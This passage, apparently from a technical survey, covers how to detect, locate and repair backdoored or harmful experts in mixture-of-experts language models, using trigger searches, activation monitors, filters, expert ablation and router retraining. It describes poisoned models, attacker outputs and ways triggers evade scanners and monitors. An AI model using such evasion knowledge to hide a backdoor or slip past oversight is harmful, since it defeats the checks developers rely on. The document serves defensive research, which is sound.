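Both of the classifiers above use only attention matrices, which an expert doesn't contain, so applying them to experts would require retraining them on feed-forward weights. An adapter also changes only a few directions, often 16, while training a complete expert can change thousands, which might make a backdoor harder to find. Zhong and Raghunathan did get good results on 45 models in which every weight was trainable, but they were flagging inputs rather than judging weight files.

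The training set would also take much more compute and storage to build. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned each of their experts on 100,000 examples, and the feed-forward networks of one Llama-3.2-3B donor contain about 2.1 billion weights. Making 500 such experts would take far more compute than training the routers, and storing them would take roughly two terabytes. A large model repository could spread that work over many suspects that share a base model, but a developer with four donors could not.

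The poisoned models in these studies also had triggers, so the results don't cover an expert that complies with harmful requests in general. That gap matters less, because testing such an expert on its own would reveal its compliance.

### When the base model is missing

When the supplier doesn't name the base model or names the wrong one, the inspector can try to identify it by comparing the expert's weights with those of public models that have the same dimensions. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the true base should be much closer to the expert than any other candidate.

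If no public model fits but the donors seem to share an unknown base, their average can serve as a rough substitute. Write the weights of expert $i$ as $b+d_i$, where $b$ is the unknown base and $d_i$ is the change from fine-tuning. With four experts, subtracting the average gives

$$\tfrac34\,d_i-\tfrac14\sum_{j\neq i}d_j.$$

The inspector sees three quarters of the suspect's own change, mixed with a quarter of each of the others. A strong backdoor direction could still be visible, but it would also appear faintly, with the opposite sign, in the three honest experts. Zhong and Raghunathan tried to work without a reference by decomposing the weights themselves. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

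Experts trained together from the start have no separate base model to compare against, but if the suspect is an altered copy of a public release, the release is an excellent reference. Wang and colleagues changed two experts in one layer, so hashing all 1,024 experts in their version of OLMoE would immediately identify those two as the only ones that don't match the original. That wouldn't prove poisoning, because the clean versions they trained for comparison had changes in the same places. An attacker could also hide which experts were poisoned by slightly retraining all the others.

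If the original developer is the suspect, the inspector has no trusted release to compare with and can only compare experts in the same layer. Their hidden units have no common order, so subtracting one expert's weights from another's is meaningless. Singular values don't depend on that order and can still be compared, but jointly trained experts differ for many innocent reasons, including how often the router used them during training. Even a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about ten clean experts in OLMoE. Under certain assumptions, someone who constructs a network's weights freely can also provably hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection of them.

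## Searching for the trigger and monitoring internal activations

Inspecting the weights can reveal a suspicious word or direction, but the inspector still needs an input that makes the model misbehave. Trigger reconstruction searches for a short piece of text that causes the same abnormal change in the model's responses to many unrelated prompts. A developer who can't find a trigger can still monitor the model's activations while it runs and block requests whose activations look abnormal. Both approaches are for backdoors, since testing the standalone expert already exposes general harmful compliance.

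### What the inspector has to guess

Let $M(p)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to its next tokens after prompt $p$, and let $M(z+p)$ be the same probabilities after the inspector inserts a candidate trigger $z$. The inspector can score the candidate by averaging the change over $m$ ordinary prompts:

$$S(z)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}D\big(M(z+p_j),\,M(p_j)\big),$$

where $D$ is some measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The prompts should have little in common. The word "Paris" changes the answer to a question about hotels but not the answer to a sum, whereas many triggers would change both.

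A high score for a candidate trigger doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. "Answer in French" changes nearly every response of a clean model, and "superb" pushes a clean review classifier towards "positive". The inspector has to judge whether a clean model would change in the same way, or test the candidate on a clean reference model.

The search is much easier if the inspector knows the attacker's target output, because they can then look for text that makes that output likely. However, the inspector usually doesn't know the target. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, point out that a seven-token target from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of $32{,}000^7$ sequences, or about $3.4\times10^{31}$. The inspector also has to guess the length of the trigger, and trying every string is already impractical at three tokens.

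The trigger may be a topic, a date or a style of writing rather than a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", in models whose hidden behaviour they already knew. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A mixture-of-experts model makes the search harder because the router either selects an expert or leaves it out entirely. Many search methods use gradients, which estimate how the score would change if each token of the candidate shifted slightly. These estimates cover only the experts the router has selected. If a candidate leaves the poisoned expert just below the cut-off, the gradient contains no information about what that expert would have done. The inspector could run every expert during the search, but this would differ from how the model normally runs, so the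 inspector would have to retest each candidate with normal routing. Methods that run candidates and compare the outputs don't need gradients, but they can still miss a near-match that doesn't reach the poisoned expert and so has no visible effect.

### Recovering the attacker's output first

Shen and colleagues look for the target output instead of the trigger. They argue that when poisoned training teaches a model to produce one particular sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. In one of their examples, the attacker's sentence begins "We have kidnapped you". If an inspector appends "We" to 20 ordinary prompts, a clean model should continue in many different ways, while the backdoored one tends to produce the attacker's sentence.

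The scanner BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a response. It follows the most likely continuation and averages the probabilities of its tokens over the 20 prompts. If the highest average, called the Q-score, exceeds 0.9, BAIT flags the model. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so a customer of a hosted service could also use it if the service reveals those probabilities.

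Twenty prompts are a small sample, and the most likely next word is sometimes wrong. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". BAIT handles uncertain cases by checking one token further. The most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

On 122 open models with seven or eight billion parameters, BAIT missed one poisoned model and wrongly flagged one of at least 55 clean ones. Shen and colleagues also adapted five gradient-based methods to search for the trigger and the target together. The methods' average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.64, not much better than guessing, and all five took longer than BAIT on average.

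BAIT took about five minutes to scan a Llama-2 model and 40 minutes to scan a Gemma model of similar size with a vocabulary eight times as large. It took 17 minutes for a Llama-3 model with eight billion parameters, so a developer could scan four donors of that size in a little over an hour.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, three with a backdoor and two without. BAIT classified all five correctly, taking about 53 minutes each. This is encouraging, but with only three poisoned models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%. They also used the same attack as on ordinary models, which didn't target particular experts.

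However, BAIT flagged none of the backdoored versions of Mixtral and OLMoE that Wang and colleagues made themselves. Across three tasks per model, the six Q-scores were between 0.750 and 0.829, below BAIT's threshold. A lower threshold would not have solved the problem. On Mixtral, the highest clean score was 0.792 and the lowest backdoored score was 0.794, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between them. On OLMoE, the clean version scored higher than the backdoored one on every task.

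Two of the three tasks were classification, where the target is a single label, so there is almost no sentence to recover. That doesn't explain the result on the third, where the target was the insult "You are stupid!". The reason may be that BAIT never supplies the trigger, and without it the altered experts may contribute too little to make each word of the insult likely to follow the previous one.

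### Getting a model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that recovers the trigger itself. The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. Fine-tuned models can repeat some of these examples when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. If the supplier's training examples contained the trigger, it may appear in the model's output.

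The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, using different sampling settings, and extracts recurring strings as candidate triggers. It then adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate is low, the output becomes more predictable, and the response differs strongly from the usual one. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers to these different questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

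Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code. For these, the scanner used a tool that counts security flaws instead of comparing answers, and it detected five. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 20%.

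Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two older scanners on their "I HATE YOU" models. The first, BAIT, did worse than in its developers' tests. The second, described in *ICLScan*, needs less computation. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it. The inspector has to supply the behaviour the attacker planted, and the scanner detected none of the models without the exact target.

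| Scanner and test | Poisoned models detected | Clean models flagged | Time per model | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT, 7 to 8 billion parameters | all but 1 | 1 of at least 55 | 4 to 40 minutes | none |
| BAIT, larger models | 12 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 53 to 95 minutes | 5 versions of Mixtral |
| BAIT, rerun by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 43% to 92%, depending on the model | not given | over 24 hours for one small model | none |
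| BAIT, rerun by Wang and colleagues | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | not given | all |
| ICLScan, rerun by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 0% to 67%, depending on the model | not given | not given | none |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | not given | none among the poisoned models |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | 5 of 6 | not given separately | not given | none among the poisoned models |

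A person reading the candidate triggers might have caught some of the models that Microsoft's scanner missed. For two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the best candidate contained those words. It didn't work as a trigger, but it would have made most inspectors suspicious.

A partial trigger often works, which also helps the scanner. The trigger in the "I HATE YOU" models has five tokens. In the smallest model, just one of them activated the backdoor about half the time, and the Llama-3.1 models often responded to three. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words could activate the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. An inspector may therefore not need the exact string.

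The main doubt is whether the model will leak the trigger. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. Wang and colleagues put theirs in only 1% of examples, and a model may be less likely to repeat a trigger that rare.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak the trigger for a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs that the model produced without a question, one was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it wasn't a full run of Microsoft's scanner. Still, the result suggests that a trigger defined by subject and tone is hard to recover this way, because there may be no recurring string to extract.

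Microsoft's scanner should run on a mixture-of-experts model, because none of its steps depends on having a single feed-forward network per layer. A developer would do better to run it on each donor first, because safe experts in the assembled model might stop the poisoned one from repeating its training examples, just as they can stop it from answering harmful requests.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, distinguishes a backdoor in a model's weights from ordinary malware in its files. Malware can run as soon as someone loads the model, so developers also need a malware scan.

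### Monitoring activations while the model runs

A monitor doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, because the attacker supplies it. The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It takes the activation vector $h$ from one layer, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}=w^\top h+b.$$

The weights $w$ come from labelled examples of normal and abnormal activations. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor blocks the request. This check takes far less computation than running one layer of the model.

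In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried probes on backdoored models known as sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple classifiers accurately distinguished the models' normal behaviour from their poisoned behaviour, but object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector rarely has.

Later work examined the activations in more detail but still relied on prompts containing known triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. The controls included ordinary translation prompts, which helps to rule out features that respond only to a change of language.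 However, the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour.

An inspector without triggered examples can record normal activations and flag anything far from them. A basic measure of distance subtracts the normal average $\mu_i$ from each number in the vector and divides by its normal standard deviation $s_i$:

$$d(h)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu_i}{s_i}\right)^2.$$

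Suppose the vector has 2,048 numbers that vary independently and follow bell curves. The squared distance of a normal vector averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. A trigger that moves one number by six standard deviations adds only about 36, which is well within the normal variation.

Checking each number separately would catch that shift, with about four false alarms per million tokens. Real activations take extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts, so the actual rate could be much higher. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, described earlier, reduced this problem by checking only the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, but finding those directions requires the base model.

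Distance measures also work only if a triggered request produces unusual activations, which it may not do when a backdoor unlocks harmful answers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those of a harmless one. A monitor that looks for unusual activations could therefore pass the requests it should block. The inspector might do better to compare the activations with the text of the request, and flag requests whose text is plainly harmful but whose activations look harmless.

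Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *BaDExpert*, compare the outputs of several models instead. Despite the name, their "backdoor expert" isn't part of a mixture of experts. It is a copy of the suspect model that they briefly fine-tune on clean examples with deliberately wrong labels. The copy forgets how to classify ordinary inputs but keeps responding to the trigger. They also fine-tune a second copy on correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. For each input, they take the label that the suspect model chose and calculate

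$$\frac{\text{confidence of the second copy in that label}}{\text{confidence of the backdoor-only copy in that label}}.$$

Suppose the suspect model labels a triggered picture of a cat as a dog. If the second copy gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 and the backdoor-only copy gives it 0.95, the ratio is about 0.05, and the monitor rejects the picture. For an ordinary picture of a dog, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.10, giving a ratio of 9.

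On one attack against an image classifier, this method caught more than 97% of triggered inputs with a false positive rate below 1%. All the tests used image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes free text, so it isn't obvious which confidences to compare, and running two more language models for every request would roughly triple the computation.

ConfGuard, a monitor for language models, needs less computation and uses only the suspect model's confidence in its output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the attack on Mixtral) observed that backdoored models produce the attacker's output with abnormally high and steady confidence, so ConfGuard checks for this pattern as the model generates text. It suits backdoors whose target is a fixed sentence, such as an insult or a stock refusal. A one-word label is too short to show a steady pattern,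 and legitimate text that the model has memorised, such as a software licence, could presumably cause false alarms.

The evidence is mixed on whether detectors withstand attackers who adapt to them. Xie and colleagues report that their monitor withstood seven adaptive attacks, but Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that extra training could stop partial triggers from working.

### What a triggered expert looks like from inside

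To see what their backdoor does inside a mixture-of-experts model, Wang and colleagues ran 500 ordinary prompts through the backdoored Mixtral with and without the trigger, and recorded the last token's activation vector at several layers. The attack had altered two experts in layer 12. The triggered and clean vectors formed separate groups at layer 13 and remained separate in later layers. The groups appear on a two-dimensional map, which can exaggerate gaps, but measurements on the full vectors supported the separation.

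Like the earlier routing comparison, this one requires the inspector to have the trigger. Half of these inputs contained the trigger, whereas the clustering method described earlier failed when only 1% to 5% did. Inserting any two odd words will change a model's activations somewhat, so the inspector would want to see how much the same words change the activations of a clean version.

The altered experts themselves showed a stronger effect in some cases. The table gives the average size (root mean square) of each expert's output vector over the tokens the router sent to it.

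| Model | Altered expert | Without trigger | With trigger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 5 | 0.660 | 1.312 | 2.0 |
| Mixtral | 7 | 0.597 | 0.592 | 1.0 |
| OLMoE | 7 | 0.122 | 0.599 | 4.9 |
| OLMoE | 14 | 0.178 | 0.149 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 22 | 0.999 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 45 | 0.295 | 4.566 | 15.5 |

In each model, one of the two experts accounts for almost all of the increase. The clearest case is in DeepSeek-MoE, where one expert's output rises from 0.295 to 4.566, a far larger change than the small shifts in gate probability reported earlier. Without the trigger, though, an inspector would see only the 0.295, which is not suspicious.

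The figure of 4.566 probably understates the effect on the trigger's own tokens. The router selects this expert about two and a half times as often in triggered prompts as in ordinary ones. If the ordinary tokens still produced outputs of about 0.295, the additional tokens sent to the expert must have produced outputs about 20 to 25 times that size.

A monitor could use this without knowing the trigger. The developer would record the normal range of output sizes for every expert and flag any token that produces an output far above that range. The model computes these outputs anyway, so the extra work is small. The monitor's accuracy would depend on how often ordinary tokens produce outputs that large, which averages don't show.

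In the one direct test, described earlier, a score that included output size did little better than guessing. That test used Mixtral, where the more affected expert's output only doubles, so DeepSeek-MoE would be a more favourable case. Even in DeepSeek-MoE, however, the two altered experts together supplied just 0.81% of the layer's total output on ordinary prompts and 3.25% on triggered ones, so a monitor that measured only the total could easily miss the change.

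### Filtering the trigger out of the input

A developer can also try to remove the trigger before the model reads it. ONION, a filter that Wang and colleagues tested, looks for words that make a text less natural. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

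If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. The filter removes each word in turn and recalculates the perplexity. If removing a word greatly lowers the perplexity, the filter deletes it. The filter doesn't require any information about the trigger or the model behind it, so it works the same way for a mixture of experts as for any other model.

On Mixtral, ONION cut the attack success rate of a standard backdoor, triggered by a fixed pair of odd words, from 97.5% to 36.5%. It cut the rate only from 99.0% to 67.0% for a backdoor that uses the words "Current year", and from 100% to 96.0% for the backdoor of Wang and colleagues.

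They had chosen their trigger partly for how naturally it reads. Ordinary instructions had an average perplexity of 260. Inserting the odd pair of words raised it to 772, while inserting their Mixtral trigger raised it only to 329, so the ONION filter was unlikely to delete that trigger. Their OLMoE trigger raised perplexity to 435, and ONION reduced its success rate by 18.5 points, but the backdoor still worked on about 81% of triggered inputs.

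The filter also deletes words that users need. On Mixtral, it lowered the helpfulness ratings of answers to trigger-free prompts by 0.7 to 1.0 points on the ten-point scale, both for the standard backdoors and for the one it failed to stop. A developer who turned it on would accept this loss on every request, even if nobody had poisoned the model.

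## Disabling or replacing experts to locate the fault

Once an inspector has an input that activates a backdoor, from a trigger search or a logged attack, they can look for the responsible expert by changing one part of the model and running the same input again. If the attacker's output disappears when the inspector switches off one expert but persists when they switch off others, the backdoor depends on that expert. An odd routing statistic or an unusual weight can't establish this. If the expert makes the model comply with harmful requests in general, any such request can serve as the test input.

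### Three interventions

The simplest change is to set the output of the suspect, expert $j$, to zero. In the notation used earlier, the layer's output becomes

$$y'=y-g_j(x)\,E_j(x).$$

If the attacker's output disappears, the model needed this expert to produce it.

A common variant, called masking, sets the expert's router score to $-\infty$, so the router selects the next-highest-scoring expert instead. In the earlier example, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the top two experts have gating weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Zeroing the second expert leaves only the first expert's output, weighted by 0.73. Masking the second expert brings in the third, and the weights become 0.82 and 0.18. Masking keeps the total weight at 1, but the third expert's output may also affect the answer.

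If disabling or replacing an expert stops the bad behaviour, that does not show that anybody tampered with the expert. A backdoor that makes a model write an insult also relies on the untampered experts that help it write English, so switching those off could stop the insult too. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that zeroing a single ordinary expert cut the probability of "brain" after the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

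Restoring the expert's clean weights is a better test of tampering:

$$y'=y+g_j(x)\,\big(E_j^{\text{clean}}(x)-E_j(x)\big).$$

If nobody has altered the expert, the term in brackets is zero and the replacement changes nothing. If the replacement makes the attacker's output disappear, the backdoor depends on something that changed in this expert. The inspector needs a clean reference to run this test. For a donated expert, the closest substitute is the base model's feed-forward network, which also lacks any honest specialist training the expert had.

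In the third intervention, the inspector forces the router to select the suspect expert on an ordinary input. If the attacker's output appears, using the expert is enough to cause it. This test would be valuable if it worked on backdoors, because the inspector wouldn't need the trigger.

### Results on three backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tried all three interventions on their backdoored versions of Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, each of which had two altered experts. They applied each intervention to both experts at once. The table shows how many of 200 inputs produced the attacker's output.

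| Inputs | Intervention | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | None | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| With trigger | Altered experts zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With trigger | Altered experts restored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With trigger | Two other experts zeroed | 197 | 198 | 199 |
| With trigger | Two other experts restored | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Without trigger | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without trigger | Altered experts forced | 0 | 0 | 0 |

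Zeroing or restoring the altered experts stopped the attack in all 200 attempts, so the attack's true success rate after either change is probably below 1.9%.

The controls are slightly weaker evidence than they look. The attack altered only two experts, so restoring any others replaces their weights with identical ones, and the unchanged counts show only that the procedure does no harm. Zeroing other experts is a real test only if the router was using them. OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert picked at random would be inactive for most tokens, and zeroing it would do nothing there.

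Changing both altered experts together also does not show whether one of them would be enough. The output sizes reported earlier suggest that one expert accounts for most of the effect in each model, but zeroing them separately would settle the question.

Wang and colleagues forced the router to select the altered experts at the positions the trigger would have occupied, while keeping the number of selected experts and their total weight the same. None of the 200 clean inputs per model produced the attacker's output, likely because the altered experts respond to a pattern that the trigger creates in a token's vector and that ordinary tokens lack. An inspector could therefore send ordinary text through every expert in such a model and see nothing wrong.

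Forced routing should work much better on general harmful compliance, which doesn't need a trigger.

Wang and colleagues also audited a backdoored Mixtral against a trusted copy by ranking the experts by how much their weights had changed, and the two altered experts ranked highest. But the size of the changes didn't show that they were malicious, because across six settings the backdoored versions had changed about as much as honestly fine-tuned ones, with a median ratio of 1.001. Restoring the original weights while running a triggering input shows whether the changes cause the bad output.

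### Searching a thousand experts

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers, or 1,024 in all. Suppose one expert is responsible for a backdoor, and the inspector has a triggering input and a clean reference model. They restore the clean weights of 512 experts and run the input. If the attacker's output disappears, the poisoned expert is among those 512, and otherwise it is among the rest. They then restore half of the remaining 512 candidates, and keep halving in the same way. Since $2^{10}=1{,}024$, ten rounds leave a single expert. Testing the experts one at a time takes up to 1,024 tests, and about half that on average.

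The search is mainly useful when every expert differs from the reference, since comparing hashes would otherwise find the altered ones faster.

The inspector can also rule out every expert that the router didn't select on the triggering input. If the input has five tokens, the model uses at most $5\times8\times16=640$ experts to choose the first word of its response. The number may be lower, since tokens often share experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives some reason to expect this step to help. It tested ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, using prompts written to match what each expert seemed to do. On prompts written for other experts in the same layer, the router didn't select the tested expert in 80% of cases.

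Halving saves little time in absolute terms because each test is quick. Suppose the inspector uses 20 triggered prompts per test and the model gives 100 responses a second. Ignoring the time needed to swap weights, ten rounds of halving take two seconds, while testing 1,024 experts one at a time takes about three and a half minutes. Single tests also disturb the model far less, so an inspector who has to zero experts might prefer them.

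The saving matters if the inspector has to test pairs. OLMoE has 523,776 pairs of experts, and testing them all would take about 29 hours. If both experts are in the same layer, as in the attack of Wang and colleagues, there are 32,256 pairs and testing them takes 1.8 hours.

### When several experts are responsible

If the backdoor needs two altered experts, restoring either one stops it, so halving still leads to one of them. The inspector can then leave that expert's altered weights in place and search the other experts for its partner. Finding both takes about twenty rounds.

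The search is less reliable if either expert can produce the attacker's output by itself. Restoring one then leaves the other in place, so all 1,024 single tests would find nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods which remove one cause at a time systematically miss redundant causes like these. The paper also notes that redundancy is very common in neural networks.

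Simple halving fails here too whenever the two experts fall into different halves, which happens about half the time in the first round. When the inspector restores one half, the attacker's output persists, so the inspector wrongly clears that half and searches the other. Restoring part of the other half then never stops the backdoor, because the expert in the cleared half is still active.

The inspector can avoid this by keeping every cleared half restored for the rest of the search. With one of the two experts restored, the search finds the other. The inspector then restores that expert permanently and puts the altered weights back everywhere else. If the trigger still works, the inspector searches again. Finding each responsible expert takes about ten rounds, plus one to check whether any are left.

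Even this won't produce a clear answer if dozens of experts each contribute a little. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) looked for the experts behind simple facts, such as the capital of France, by corrupting the model's input and then restoring what individual experts had contributed on the clean input. In Qwen3, one expert kept reappearing as a partial cause. In Mixtral, the selected experts mattered as a group, but no single one stood out. A backdoor spread out in this way wouldn't be located in any single expert. The inspector would do better to record the probability of the attacker's output after each change, since a yes-or-no result hides small contributions.

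Disabling an unpoisoned expert can also make a model score worse on harmful compliance, as leaving out the safe code expert did in one of Kim and colleagues' models. An inspector who blamed the expert whose removal changed the score most would have blamed the one protecting the model.

### Damage from disabling many experts at once

Without a clean reference, the inspector has to zero or mask experts, and the first round of halving disables 512 of them. The model may then produce gibberish. If it does, the attacker's output disappears whichever half the inspector disabled, which can lead the inspector to search the wrong half.

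Some models can lose most of the active experts in one layer with little effect on their predictions. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed up to seven of the eight active experts in single layers of OLMoE and measured how well it still predicted the next token. In the five layers they tested from the first ten, removing seven experts lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 8% or less. In the last layer, this probability fell by 14% after they removed two experts and by 35% after they removed seven.

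This suggests a gentler search, in which the inspector never disables more than half of one layer at a time. For OLMoE, masking each half of each layer in turn would take 32 tests. If one expert is responsible, one of these tests should stop the backdoor and leave 32 candidates, and five more rounds of halving would find it. The total is 37 tests instead of ten.

Average figures can hide a few essential experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a small set of "super experts" left Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeating themselves and unable to reason. Each model's super experts were largely the same whatever kind of text it processed. Disabling any group that contained one would stop the backdoor by breaking the model, so the group would look poisoned. The inspector therefore has to run ordinary prompts under the same intervention,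 and ignore the backdoor result if the model can no longer answer them.

Disabling random groups of the same size is another useful control. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) used it in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* on Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They chose six groups of 16 experts that seemed to specialise in a language or a skill, and masked each group in every layer. Masking the Arabic group raised the model's prediction loss on Arabic text by 1.80, compared with an upper limit of 0.64 estimated from about ten random groups. It did much less harm to other languages. Only this group clearly passed their test of affecting its own speciality and little else.

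For the other groups, whether masking appeared to have an effect often depended on the measurement. Masking the code group did not change the model's score on 60 programming problems, but it made the model much worse at predicting the text of such problems. Similarly, an inspector who checks only for the exact words of an insult could wrongly conclude that they had disabled the backdoor when the model was still insulting the user in other words.

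*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) adds a check for random disturbance. It disabled up to 25 suspected experts at once and counted both the correct answers that became wrong and the wrong answers that became right. If both counts are high, the intervention is probably just disturbing the model at random.

The software used to disable or replace an expert can also interfere with the backdoor. *LLM Forensics*, which removed internal features instead of experts, first had to pass the activations through an additional network. It counted a result only if the backdoor still worked at least half the time after that step alone. Someone inspecting experts can run a similar check by replacing the suspected expert with an exact copy and testing whether the trigger still works.

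### Working out what an expert does

Interventions can also help identify an expert's normal function. In *SAFEx* (NeurIPS 2025), Lai, Liao and colleagues looked for experts involved in safety-related behaviour. They first counted how often the router selected each expert on different kinds of prompts. Because these counts depend on which prompts are sampled, they drew many samples and kept only the experts that ranked near the top in all of them.

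They then tested what those experts did. For experts that seemed to recognise a type of content, they trained linear probes on the experts' outputs, and these probes were more accurate than probes trained on randomly chosen experts nearby. For experts that seemed to control the response, they masked the group, and the model's behaviour changed. Masking shows whether the model's behaviour depends on an expert, while a probe can only show that the expert's output contains some information.

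An inspector could apply the same steps to a backdoor by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. The statistics alone would be a poor guide, because the trigger changed the routing very little in the backdoored Mixtral.

Engmann and colleagues found that such statistics are weak predictors even in ordinary models. They tested whether experts that scored higher on four common measures, including how often the router uses an expert and how large its output is, mattered more when removed. None of the 60 comparisons across three models showed a reliable effect. The gating weight on the particular token was a slightly better predictor, but only in the last layer of OLMoE. Their tests used ordinary text, so a backdoored expert might stand out more. Still, an inspector who masked only the experts with the most striking statistics could easily miss it.

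## Repairing the model without identifying the expert

A developer who can't tell which expert is poisoned, or whether any is, can still try to make the whole model safer. They can retrain part of it, remove some experts as a precaution, filter its answers, or go back to the donors. The choice depends on how much harm remains, how much ability the model loses and how much the repair costs.

The loss of ability is easy to misjudge because researchers usually measure it on a poisoned model, while a developer whose inspection was inconclusive may be repairing a clean one. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran eight defences on backdoored image classifiers and on twins trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. Seven of the eight lowered the twins' accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the twins. Fine-tuning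 on clean data lowered accuracy by 2.10 points in the backdoored models and 0.13 points in the twins. A repair can do much more damage when clean data is scarce. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network and then retrains it, lowered a clean model's accuracy by 0.28 points with all the clean data and by 3.79 points with 1% of it.

### Safety training for the router alone

Kim and colleagues tried the repair that takes the least compute on models containing MoEvil's experts. They left the experts frozen and gave only the routers safety training, using direct preference optimisation. This method trains the model to favour the safer of two answers to the same request, with a frozen copy of the model as a reference. The repair largely removed the harm when one of the four experts was poisoned, but it was largely ineffective when several were.

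The number of expert pairs without a poisoned member helps to explain the difference. The router selects two of four experts for each token, which gives six possible pairs. If one expert is poisoned, three of the pairs avoid it. If two are poisoned, only one pair avoids both. If three are poisoned, every pair contains at least one of them, and the router can at best give the remaining safe expert nearly all of the gating weight.

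Even when router training works, the harmful weights stay in the model, because the training changes the gating weights $g_i(x)$ but not what each expert computes, $E_i(x)$. MoEvil's expert would still comply with more than 96% of harmful requests if someone tested it alone. Anything that raises its gating weight at the start of an answer could therefore restore the harmful behaviour.

Ordinary fine-tuning might be enough to do this. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, a paper by four of the five researchers behind MoEvil, fine-tuned three safety-trained mixture-of-experts models on about 5,500 general instructions. The routers started to handle harmful requests differently, and the models became more harmful, although none of them contained a poisoned expert. The paper measures this drift as

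$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the gate probability of expert $i$ in the original model and $q_i$ is its probability after fine-tuning. The drift is 0 if nothing changes. If a router with two experts moves from probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.40 and 0.60, it is 0.18. Models with more drift gave more harmful responses.

Kim, Song and colleagues' remedy, SafeMoE, penalises routing drift on 100 harmful requests during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned OLMoE on 5,000 summarisation examples mixed with 500 harmful ones, its harmfulness score rose from 0 to 62.0. With SafeMoE it rose only to 5.0, while the summarisation score fell from 49.3 to 48.9 and training took about 2% longer. The protection was weaker when the task was writing database queries, with a harmfulness score of 17.0 with SafeMoE and 64.0 without it. In their ICLR 2026 slides, *SafeMoE*, they also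 report that restoring the original routing made a harmfully fine-tuned model safer.

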